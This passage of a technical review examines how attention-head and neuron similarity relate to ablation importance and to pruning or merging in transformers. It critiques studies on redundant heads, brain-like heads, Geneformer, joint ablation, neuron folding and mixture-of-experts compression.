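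*Specialization of softmax attention heads* (2026) describes a simplified model in which surplus heads do nothing useful. With $H$ heads and a task with $F$ hidden features, about $H - F$ heads can be removed with little loss, leaving roughly one per feature. Softmax forces every head to put its attention somewhere, so a head that doesn't focus on the relevant token attends to irrelevant ones and adds noise. With alternatives to softmax that let such heads reduce their attention, the model depends on all the necessary heads, which become strongly specialised.

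More recent work also treats a head's importance as dependent on the other heads. *A Capacity-Based Rationale for Multi-Head Attention* (2025) says that a head's effect changes with context and can't be assessed in isolation, and cites as evidence a method that learns a gate for every head.

Joint ablation can detect such dependence, but its results are easy to misread. If two heads are redundant, removing both does more damage than the two single removals added together. *Gotta Catch them all* (2026) studies heads involved in sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. For one pair of heads in layer 22, the damage from removing both was 0.004, while the damage from removing each alone summed to 0.019. Removing at least one of the heads alone must therefore have done more than twice the damage of removing both. The paper calls the pair strongly redundant and describes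 the heads as mutually substitutable backups, but these results look more like two heads whose effects partly cancel.

### Heads that resemble human brain responses

Some researchers have compared heads with something outside the model. Their scores don't measure agreement among heads, and two heads that score well against the same outside target may still agree little with each other unless the scores are very high. If each head has a correlation of $r$ with the target, their correlation with each other is at least $2r^2 - 1$. This minimum is 0.62 at $r = 0.9$, but −0.5 at $r = 0.5$. Two identical heads can also both be unrelated to the target.

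Pinier, Opiełka and colleagues (2026), in *Which Attention Heads Are Like the Human Head?*, used puzzles where the solver gives the next symbol in a sequence, such as B after AAABAAA. They had brain recordings (EEG) of people solving eight types of these puzzles. For each of the 28 pairs of types, they calculated how much the average signal at the front of the scalp differed between the two types. They calculated the same differences from each head's output. A head's brain score is the rank correlation between the two sets of differences.

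They compared the brain score with a patching score. To compute the patching score, they scrambled the pattern in a prompt, replaced one head's output with its average from intact prompts, and measured how much the right answer's probability rose. Across 17 models with 3 to 72 billion parameters, the rank correlation between the two scores averaged 0.017 and never exceeded 0.077.

Part of the reason may be that most heads have almost no effect on the answer, which makes their order hard to measure. In Llama-3.1-70B, two estimates of the patching effects correlated at 0.983 in size but only 0.60 in rank. The ablation results are therefore more informative. Pinier and colleagues zeroed growing sets of heads in the order each score gave and tested each model on 200 puzzles. They compared the accuracy loss with the average loss from five random orders.

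| Heads removed first | Largest loss beyond random removal | Share of heads removed at that point |
|---|---|---|
| Highest patching score | 42.6 points | 12.5% |
| Highest concept score | 20.7 points | 19.5% |
| Highest brain score | 12.8 points | 24.5% |

The concept score measures how consistently a head's output distinguishes the puzzle types across languages and answer formats. Patching scores did best, which is unsurprising because they estimate each head's effect on the same kind of puzzle. Random choice is a fairer comparison for the brain score, which beat it in 15 of the 17 models. Resemblance to the brain signal therefore has some predictive value, though much less than a direct causal estimate. The scalp signal is also narrow, consisting of 28 numbers averaged over people who contributed unequal amounts of data.

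#### Common and uncommon attention profiles

Another part of the study comes closer to testing agreement within a model. Pinier and colleagues grouped the most brain-like heads in Llama-3.1-70B by where they attend and found two main profiles. "Novelty" heads attend to the symbol that appears only once, and "repetition" heads attend to symbols that recur. They compared every head in all 17 models with both profiles, counting a correlation of at least 0.5 as a match. On average, 46.7% of heads matched the novelty profile and 17.5% the repetition profile.

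A head close to the novelty profile therefore attends to the puzzle in much the same way as a large share of the heads in its model. Removing these heads first was mostly less harmful than removing random ones. In Llama-3.1-70B, accuracy fell from 71.5% to 63.5% without the 800 most novelty-like heads, but to below 50% without 800 random ones. Removing repetition heads, which are less common, lowered accuracy more than random removal did, by up to 11.2 points. At first sight, heads with the more common profile seem more dispensable.

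The effect of removing these heads probably depends a great deal on which layers they occupy, but the random sets matched the others only in number. For a follow-up in Llama-3.1-70B, Pinier and colleagues took the 130 most repetition-like heads and chose 130 novelty heads from roughly the same layers. Removing the repetition heads lowered accuracy by 5.5 points, while removing the novelty heads lowered it by 15. This reversed the earlier order, and removing these 130 novelty heads lowered accuracy more than removing the 800 most typical heads had.

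The same follow-up included heads that matched neither profile, drawn from the repetition heads' layers in the same proportions. Removing 25 of these lowered the log probability of the right answer by 0.090 nats on average over five draws, compared with 0.059 for removing all 130 repetition heads. That is about eight times as much per head, if the effects are roughly additive. This is weak evidence that removing heads with unusual attention patterns does more harm, but it comes from one model and one task, and heads that match neither profile could still share a third profile.

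### Heads that recover known gene regulation

In *Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression*, Kendiukhov (2026) also compared attention heads with an outside reference. The study used Geneformer, a transformer trained on gene activity in individual cells, with genes in place of words. Biologists hope its attention shows which genes regulate which others. Kendiukhov ranked the model's 324 heads by how well each one's attention recovered known regulatory pairs from a database, then zeroed the top heads.

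Kendiukhov's outcome measure was the AUC (0.5 is chance) for predicting from attention which genes change their activity when one gene is suppressed, tested on 280 suppressed genes.

| Heads zeroed | AUC |
|---|---|
| None | 0.704 |
| Top 5 | 0.704 |
| Top 10 | 0.704 |
| Top 20 | 0.703 |
| Top 50 | 0.701 |
| 20 random heads | 0.697 |

Removing the top-ranked heads never lowered the score by a statistically significant amount, while removing random heads caused a small but clearly significant fall. Kendiukhov concludes that the "regulatory" heads matter less than random ones. Replacing the top heads' attention with uniform attention also had no effect, and zeroing all the heads in layer 14 or the MLPs in layers 13 to 15 left the score at exactly 0.704.

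Those exact matches suggest a problem with the measurement. The paper elsewhere reports 0.704 as the score for attention in layer 13. If the ablation experiments also used attention from that layer, removing anything after it could not change the score, however much the model needs it. This might also explain why removing random heads did more damage. The regulatory signal is concentrated in late layers, so many of the top-ranked heads may come too late to affect layer 13, whereas most randomly chosen heads come before it.

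Removing the top-ranked heads changed the model's output scores 23 times as much as removing the same number of random heads, which supports this suspicion. Kendiukhov uses this result to show that the ablations did disturb the model. It also means that the regulatory heads affect the output more than random heads do, though not necessarily for the better. In any case, the AUC is a poor measure of what Geneformer needs, because Geneformer wasn't trained to predict the effects of gene suppression from attention. Ranking genes by how much their activity varies, without any model, gives an AUC of 0.881.

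### Removing a random quarter of the heads

Single ablation gives low costs to heads that have backups. Yang, Liu and Nie (2026), in *Beyond Head Importance*, tried to get around this in four transformers trained on video, each with 24 layers of 16 heads. In each of 3,000 trials per model and task, they chose a random 25% of the 384 heads and replaced their outputs with their means. They then trained a simple classifier on the model's output to recognise actions in short clips and recorded how far its accuracy fell. A head's importance is the average fall over the trials that removed it:

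$$\bar D_h = \frac{1}{N_h}\sum_{n:\,h \in S_n} D(S_n).$$

Here $S_n$ is the set of heads removed in trial $n$, $D(S_n)$ is the fall in accuracy, and $N_h$ (about 750) is the number of trials that removed head $h$.

Every trial also removes 95 other heads, so $\bar D_h$ includes a lot of damage that has nothing to do with $h$. This background is nearly the same for every head, so the ranking depends on what removing $h$ adds. If the damage is a sum of single costs and pairwise interactions, the average fall is larger in trials that remove $h$ than in trials that spare it by approximately

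$$C(h) + \tfrac14 \sum_{j \ne h} I(h,j),$$

because each other head $j$ is missing about a quarter of the time. Single ablation measures only the first term.

The second term can change the ranking. In the earlier examples, two identical components each added 3 to the margin of one prediction, and two weaker components each added 0.5 to the margin of another prediction. If every component has a 25% chance of being removed, the losses in nats are as follows.

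| Component | Cost when removed alone | Average added cost in random joint ablation |
|---|---|---|
| One of two that add 3 each | 0.046 | 0.196 |
| One of two that add 0.5 each | 0.161 | 0.175 |

Unlike single ablation, random joint ablation ranks the strong duplicates above the weak components. The average still misses some backups, such as a head that becomes active only after three particular heads are removed, because all three are removed in only about 11 of its 750 trials.

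Yang and colleagues checked the ranking by removing whole groups of heads. In the V-JEPA model, removing the top quarter of heads lowered accuracy on the action task by 34.3 points, while removing the bottom quarter raised it by 3.9 points. The top quarter also mattered for recognising objects, judging the direction of movement and telling successful actions from failed ones. When they ranked the heads separately on the action and object tasks, the correlation between the two rankings ranged from 0.17 to 0.61 across models.

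#### Predicting importance from a head's properties

They then tried to predict the importance of unseen heads from ten properties, including how far a head attends in space and time, the size of its output and its depth in the network. The rank correlation between predicted and actual importance was 0.28 for V-JEPA and 0.36 to 0.42 for the other three models. In V-JEPA, the most useful properties were short attention distances and a large change in the model's internal state after the MLP that follows the head. Measuring that change requires ablating the head.

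Each of the ten properties describes a single head without comparing it to other heads. The closest to such a comparison is how consistent a head's attention pattern is across positions, which measures similarity within one head. The modest correlations therefore show that these properties leave most of a head's importance unexplained, not that similarity between heads is a poor predictor of importance.

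The strongest evidence for collective effects came from heads that attend mainly to nearby parts of the image. Removing the most local quarter of V-JEPA's heads caused a drop of 43.6 points, compared with 34.3 for removing the most important quarter. The random trials could hardly have revealed this, because a typical trial removed only about 24 of the 96 most local heads, and the chance that any of the 3,000 trials removed even half of them is negligible.

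Yang and colleagues attribute the damage to composition, in which many short steps of attention add up to long-range communication over several layers. As evidence, they found that a small change at the centre of the image affected the edges more when they kept only the more local half of the heads than when they kept only the less local half. Redundancy could also contribute, since local heads that do similar work can compensate for one another until most of them are removed.

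They also gave each removed head a fixed attention pattern, based on its average attention at each distance and direction. This recovered 56% of the loss for the local heads and 27% for the most important ones, leaving losses of roughly 19 and 25 points. Much of what the local heads contribute therefore doesn't require attention that adapts to the video. But the experiment doesn't measure how well these heads can replace one another, which would require comparing the losses from removing smaller groups separately with the loss from removing them together.

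### Less similar heads in the Differential Transformer

One could also ask what happens to importance when the heads of a model are less alike. The Differential Transformer offers a case of this. Each of its heads computes two attention patterns and subtracts one from the other:

$$A = A_1 - \lambda A_2,$$

where $\lambda$ is a learned number. The subtraction is meant to cancel attention to irrelevant tokens, and it allows negative weights. Kong, Jang and Kwak (2025), in *Understanding Differential Transformer Unchains Pretrained Self-Attentions*, trained a 0.4-billion-parameter version and compared it with a standard transformer. Its heads had less similar attention patterns and less similar outputs by CKA, and importance was spread more evenly among them.

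The subtraction alone could account for some of the difference in attention patterns. Suppose two ordinary heads divide their attention between two tokens as (0.6, 0.4) and (0.4, 0.6). Their cosine similarity is 0.92. If each head subtracts 0.4 from both weights, the patterns become (0.2, 0) and (0, 0.2), and their similarity falls to 0, although each head still favours the same token as before by the same amount. The CKA result is more convincing because it compares the heads' outputs.

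The importance result is harder to interpret. Kong and colleagues took their importance scores from the pruning literature and don't report ablating individual heads. They also divided each score by the largest one. If four heads score 10, 2, 2 and 2, the last three scores become 0.2, but if the first head scores 4 instead, they become 0.5. The distribution then looks more even, although only the first head has changed.

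Even with perfect measurements, comparing two architectures can't establish that lower similarity between heads spreads importance more evenly, because the subtraction changes several things at once. Kong and colleagues credit the Differential Transformer with more expressive attention and smoother training as well as less redundancy, and either of the first two could affect how evenly importance is spread. The cause could also run the other way, if training that makes more heads useful also pushes them to do different things.

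They ruled out the number and width of heads as the cause of the lower similarity. Differential Transformers usually have half as many heads, each twice as wide, but a standard transformer with the same change didn't have less similar heads. Testing causation would require controlling for the other differences between the architectures too. One could train several copies of a single architecture with different penalties on head similarity, match them for overall performance and then ablate their heads. But a more even spread of importance across heads wouldn't show that removing the most similar heads in a given model hurts performance least.

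### The missing direct comparison

No published study appears to report the correlation between a head's similarity to other heads in its model and how much worse the model performs without it. Bali and colleagues come closest. They measure each head's commonness (its average similarity to the others in its layer) and the effect of removing it, but they correlate that effect only with the head's stability across training runs. Calculating the missing correlation would require no new training.

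Commonness may not be the best score for finding redundant heads, because a head with even one good substitute is redundant. In a layer of 12 heads, suppose one head has an exact twin and a similarity of 0.3 to each of the other ten. Its commonness is 0.36, while a head with a similarity of 0.5 to all the others scores 0.5 despite having no close match. Scoring each head by its similarity to its nearest match would distinguish these two cases, especially if the search included other layers and compared outputs as well as attention patterns.

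It would also help to measure how much removing heads hurts performance in two ways, by single ablation and by the random joint ablation that Yang and colleagues used. If removing a similar head does little harm because other heads can replace it, similar heads should rank higher in importance under joint ablation than under single ablation, as the strong duplicates do in the example above. If it does little harm because similar heads contribute little, they should stay near the bottom of both rankings.

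## Pruning and merging as tests of similarity

Until someone calculates that correlation, work on compressing models provides some indirect evidence. Pruning deletes components, and merging replaces several with one. If similar components are interchangeable, deleting all but one of a similar group should do little harm, and choosing what to delete by similarity should work better than choosing by other scores. *Linearity-based neural network compression* (2025) notes that most pruning methods remove the components they estimate to be least important, while a smaller number look for similar components.

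### Clustering neurons by correlation

The earlier figure of 85% redundant neurons comes from *Analyzing Redundancy in Pretrained Transformer Models* (Dalvi, Sajjad and colleagues, 2020), a study of BERT and XLNet. "Neuron" here means one coordinate of a layer's output vector, not a hidden unit of an MLP layer. BERT's base version has 768 coordinates in each of 13 layers (counting the embedding layer), or 9,984 in total.

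Dalvi and colleagues recorded every coordinate on about 44,000 tokens and defined the distance between two coordinates as $1-|\rho|$, where $\rho$ is their Pearson correlation. They started with each coordinate in its own cluster and repeatedly merged the two clusters with the smallest average distance between their members, until that distance passed a threshold. They then kept one random coordinate from each cluster and trained new classifiers on these for 11 language tasks, such as part-of-speech tagging. At a threshold of 0.7, they could discard 85% of BERT's coordinates and 92% of XLNet's without lowering the average accuracy.

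But a distance of 0.7 is a correlation of 0.3, at which one coordinate explains 9% of the variance in the other, so most of the discarded coordinates may not have been near duplicates of anything. The classifiers may have done well because the tasks need so few coordinates. When Dalvi and colleagues picked coordinates for each task by usefulness, 10 to 750 were enough to keep 97% of BERT's full performance. The clustering had kept about 1,500, and a random 1,500 might have done nearly as well.

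Training a new classifier also tests something different from an ablation. The classifier learns its own weights for the remaining coordinates, so its accuracy shows that they contain the information for the task. It doesn't show whether BERT's later layers, whose weights are fixed, could work without the removed neurons, because the experiment left BERT itself intact. The two tests can give very different results. In the earlier linear network, with neurons $x_1$ and $x_1 + 0.1x_2$, clustering would keep one of the pair, and a new classifier for a task that depends on $x_1$ would lose little accuracy. But removing either neuron from the network itself raises its error from 0 to 101.

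At a stricter threshold of 0.3, about 95% of the clusters contained only coordinates from the same or adjacent layers. This is probably partly because a coordinate's value in the residual stream partly carries over from one layer to the next, so the clustering counts one signal twice.

### Replacing two neurons with one

Merging is meant to preserve the contribution that deleting a neuron would remove. If two neurons always have the same activation, deleting the second and adding its output direction to the first's leaves the layer's output unchanged. Even in the linear network above, using the surviving neuron's value in place of the deleted one's cuts the error from 101 to about 1.

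This only works if the neurons fire alike. Suppose neuron A has activation $\max(0, x)$ and neuron B has activation $\max(0, -x)$, where both read the number $x$ from the residual stream. They write in the same direction (cosine similarity 1), and their combined output is $|x|$ times that direction. If $x$ is equally often −2, 0 and 2, the possible replacements compare as follows:

| What remains | Written at −2 | Written at 0 | Written at 2 | Mean squared error |
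|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both neurons | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| A alone | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1.33 |
| A, with B's output direction added | 0 | 0 | 4 | 2.67 |
| One neuron with averaged input weights | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2.67 |
| The best possible single neuron | 1.33 | 1.33 | 1.33 | 0.89 |

The output of a single neuron of this kind can only rise, only fall or stay constant as $x$ increases, so it can't be 2 at both ends and 0 in the middle. The best single neuron has the same output for every $x$. Both of the obvious merges do twice as much damage as deleting B.

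### Merging against weight magnitude

*Cut Less, Fold More* (Saukh, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a large comparison of merging and deletion. The merging method is folding, introduced in *Forget the Data and Fine-Tuning! Just Fold the Network to Compress* (Wang, Šikić and colleagues, 2025). Folding uses k-means clustering to group a layer's neurons by similar weight vectors, then replaces each vector with its group's mean. The deletion method, magnitude pruning, removes the neurons with the smallest weights.

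Most of their models were image classifiers, but they also trained 18 Llama-style language models with 60 million parameters each, varying the learning rate, its warmup and the weight decay. They compressed only the MLP layers and did not retrain the models. The uncompressed language models had a median perplexity of 30.4.

| Method | Median perplexity, 20% removed | Median perplexity, 50% removed |
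|---|---|---|
| Magnitude pruning | 55.3 | 357 |
| Folding | 48.0 | 219 |

Folding did better in 16 of the 18 models at 20% and in 15 at 50%. The exceptions were all models trained with the lowest peak learning rate.

Similarity may explain less of folding's advantage than it seems to. Saukh and colleagues prove that for any pruning that keeps $k$ neurons, some folding into $k+1$ groups changes the weights no more than the pruning does. Their proof puts all the deleted neurons into one extra group. The mean of a set of vectors is at least as close to them as zero is, so the result holds even if the deleted neurons have nothing in common. For example, the weight vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) have a cosine similarity of 0. Setting both to zero gives a squared error of 2, and replacing both with their mean, (0.5, 0.5), gives 1. Folding therefore has some of the advantage that mean ablation can have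 over zero ablation. Comparing folding by similarity with folding random groups of the same sizes would show how much similarity contributes.

Magnitude pruning is also a weak baseline, as results on larger models show. *Neuron merging via inverse-activation regression for post-training compression of sigmoid neural networks* (2026) reports that merging similarly outperformed magnitude pruning in networks that use sigmoid, an older activation function. It also reports that under heavy compression, grouping neurons by their weights gave better accuracy than grouping them by their activations.

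### Adding redundancy to a gradient score

Cherilyn and Safaai (2026), in *Supernodes and Halos*, tested stronger rivals on Llama-3.1-8B. They deleted half of its MLP neurons in one step, without retraining, and measured perplexity on Wikipedia text. Their own score for neuron $j$ is

$$\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}\big[(a_j\; w_{out}^j \cdot g)^2\big],$$

where $g$ is the gradient of the loss at the layer's output. It combines activation, output direction and sensitivity, as attribution does, but the squaring stops help on some tokens from cancelling harm on others. The versions in the table also exempt the top 1% of neurons in each layer from deletion.

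| Score used to choose neurons | Perplexity | Added loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| None (intact model) | 6.2 | 0 |
| Weight magnitude | 9,790 | 7.36 |
| Magnitude weighted by activation (Wanda) | 989 | 5.07 |
| Size of activation | 65.5 | 2.36 |
| Gradient score | 55.8 | 2.20 |
| Gradient score adjusted for redundancy | 54.8 | 2.18 |

Adding information about redundancy improved the result by 0.02 nats out of about 2.2, which could easily be noise. None of these rankings uses similarity alone, so the experiment shows only that similarity added very little to the gradient score. All the pruned models were also badly damaged. The best scored 30% on MMLU, a four-option knowledge test where guessing gives about 25%, compared with 69% for the intact model.

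Avoiding a few critical neurons seems to matter more. The top 1% in each layer accounted for a median of 58.7% of the total gradient score. When Cherilyn and Safaai included these neurons in the deleted half, perplexity rose above 800,000, while removing the same number of other neurons was far less damaging. Deleting critical neurons can't explain every difference in the table. Ranking by activation size deleted 19.6% of them and Wanda deleted 24.3%, yet their perplexities differ by a factor of 15.

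Redundancy had a clearer effect when the researchers removed more of the model. They identified neurons that read mainly from the parts of the residual stream where the previous layer's critical neurons write. Correlations among these neurons were 1.06 times as high as among random neurons on average, and 1.21 times as high in late layers. Deleting these neurons first helped a little when half of all neurons were removed, but when 70% were removed, it raised perplexity to 1,221, compared with 629 for the gradient score alone.

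This would be expected if the readers are partly redundant, since removing backups together can do far more damage than removing them one at a time. But the correlations are weak, and the result at 50% is shaky. Protecting some of the same neurons, the opposite policy, lowered perplexity to 42.6 in the main run but made almost no difference in a separate, controlled run.

Engineers also use similarity to choose which whole layers to delete. *SimDiff* (2026) reports that choosing layers by cosine similarity alone can make some models' performance collapse, and proposes also measuring how each layer transforms its input.

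### Merging or deleting experts

A mixture-of-experts model replaces an ordinary MLP layer with many separate MLPs, called experts. For each token, a small network called the router selects a few experts and sums their outputs, using weights that depend on the token. Qwen3-30B, for example, has 128 experts in each layer and uses 8 per token. An expert is a large group of neurons that switch on together.

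Lasby, Lazarevich and colleagues (2025), in *REAP the Experts*, compared two ways of shrinking such models. Their own method, REAP, deletes the experts that contribute least. It scores expert $j$ by

$$S_j = \mathbb{E}\big[\,g_j\,\|f_j\| \;\big|\; \text{expert } j \text{ in use}\,\big],$$

where $g_j$ is the expert's router weight, $f_j$ is its output, and the average covers only the tokens that use the expert. Leaving out the other tokens avoids penalising a specialist for being used rarely. The alternative is to merge similar experts. M-SMoE groups experts whose router scores are similar across tokens, and HC-SMoE groups those whose average outputs are close. Both then average the weights within each group.

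The router is what makes merging difficult. Suppose it gives experts $i$ and $j$ weights $g_i$ and $g_j$, and let $r = g_i/(g_i+g_j)$ be the first expert's share. In the intact model, the pair writes $(g_i+g_j)\,(r f_i + (1-r) f_j)$, and $r$ changes from token to token. A merged expert has to use one fixed share $\alpha$. If its output is the corresponding average of the original outputs, which is exact only for linear experts, the mean squared error is

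$$\mathbb{E}\big[(g_i+g_j)^2\,(r-\alpha)^2\,\|f_i-f_j\|^2\big].$$

The error from merging two experts is zero only if the router's split between them never varies or they produce the same output wherever it does. Experts can have similar average outputs without meeting either condition. Suppose expert $i$ outputs +1 on half of the tokens and −1 on the others, and expert $j$ does the opposite. Both average zero, so comparing their average outputs would show no difference. If the router always gives 0.8 to the expert that outputs +1 and 0.2 to the other, their combined output is 0.6 on every token. The merged expert outputs 0, giving a squared error of 0.36.

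Deleting expert $j$ from this pair and giving all the weight to $i$ would produce an even larger average squared error, 1.36. Lasby and colleagues accept that neither method is better in every case. They expect deletion to do better in models with many experts, where each expert's weight is small and the router's choices vary a lot.

They tested this without any retraining. With half of Qwen3-30B's experts gone, the scores were as follows, on a scale where 1 is best.

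| Method | Coding | Maths | Creative writing | Multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact model | 0.558 | 0.887 | 0.811 | 0.721 |
| Delete by contribution (REAP) | 0.541 | 0.857 | 0.718 | 0.503 |
| Delete the least used | 0.452 | 0.865 | 0.677 | 0.483 |
| Merge by router similarity (M-SMoE) | 0.397 | 0.831 | 0.725 | 0.451 |
| Merge by output similarity (HC-SMoE) | 0.364 | 0.728 | 0.008 | 0.542 |

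Deleting experts is clearly better for coding, while merging them by output similarity is better for multiple-choice questions. Lasby and colleagues suggest that an averaged expert may be good enough to choose between given answers, but that writing a long answer needs the router's finer control. Earlier studies that favoured merging had relied on multiple-choice tests and perplexity.

The comparison changes two things, though. REAP selects experts by contribution and deletes them, while M-SMoE and HC-SMoE select by similarity and average. No method in the comparison deletes all but one expert from each similar group, which would test similarity as a way of selecting. The merged experts also weren't very alike. Their weights were much further apart than an expert's weights before and after instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests. HC-SMoE left many experts unmerged and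 put the rest into a few groups of tens of experts each. A 50% compression target forces merges even if the model doesn't have that many similar experts. At 25%, the gap in coding was much smaller, with scores of 0.551 for REAP, 0.537 for M-SMoE and 0.505 for HC-SMoE.

### What retraining hides

All these language-model comparisons measured the damage before any retraining. Many compression studies retrain the smaller model, which is practical but weakens the evidence about similarity. In *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime* (2026), for example, the procedure finds pairs of neurons with a high cosine similarity, deletes one of each pair at random, fine-tunes the network and repeats. If the final network performs well, the deleted neurons may have been redundant, or fine-tuning may have adjusted the remaining neurons to compensate.

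Retraining sometimes erases large differences between compression methods. *Taxonomy and Evaluation of Structured Compression of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) compared two ways of compressing an image classifier, and the substantial gap in their accuracy became negligible after fine-tuning. But in Saukh and colleagues' image models, folding kept its lead over magnitude pruning after up to five epochs of fine-tuning.

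With enough retraining, which components are pruned can matter little. *Small LLMs* (2026) pruned language models with six methods, mostly by 50%, trained them further and compared them with small models trained from scratch. The pruned models performed better when the models trained from scratch received only as much training as the pruned models did after pruning. When the total token budgets were equal, models trained from scratch matched models pruned of whole components, and only methods that delete individual weights kept an advantage.

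Some pruning methods add back the average output of what they deleted, which resembles mean ablation. This milder repair can also make the comparison less clear. *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* (2026) omits all such corrections when it compares ways of choosing heads and channels, so that its numbers "reflect selection quality alone".

Even without repair, a pruned model can differ considerably from the intact one internally. *How Pruning Reshapes Features* (2026) compared models before and after pruning individual weights, using sparse autoencoders, which are networks that break activations into features. With half of a Llama model's weights removed, 71.1% of the original features still had a close match after Wanda pruning and 51.1% after magnitude pruning. In Gemma 3, only 30.6% had a close match after Wanda pruning. Some of the mismatch may come from training a separate autoencoder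 for each model.

A good pruning score needn't identify what the intact model relies on, either. If two neurons are exact copies, a good method deletes one arbitrarily, and the model may then depend heavily on the other, even though the intact model could have lost either. A score's ranking of neurons also depends on the text used to calculate it. When Cherilyn and Safaai computed their gradient score on Wikipedia articles, web pages, code and scientific papers, the top 1% of neurons for two different kinds of text had an average Jaccard overlap of only about 6%.
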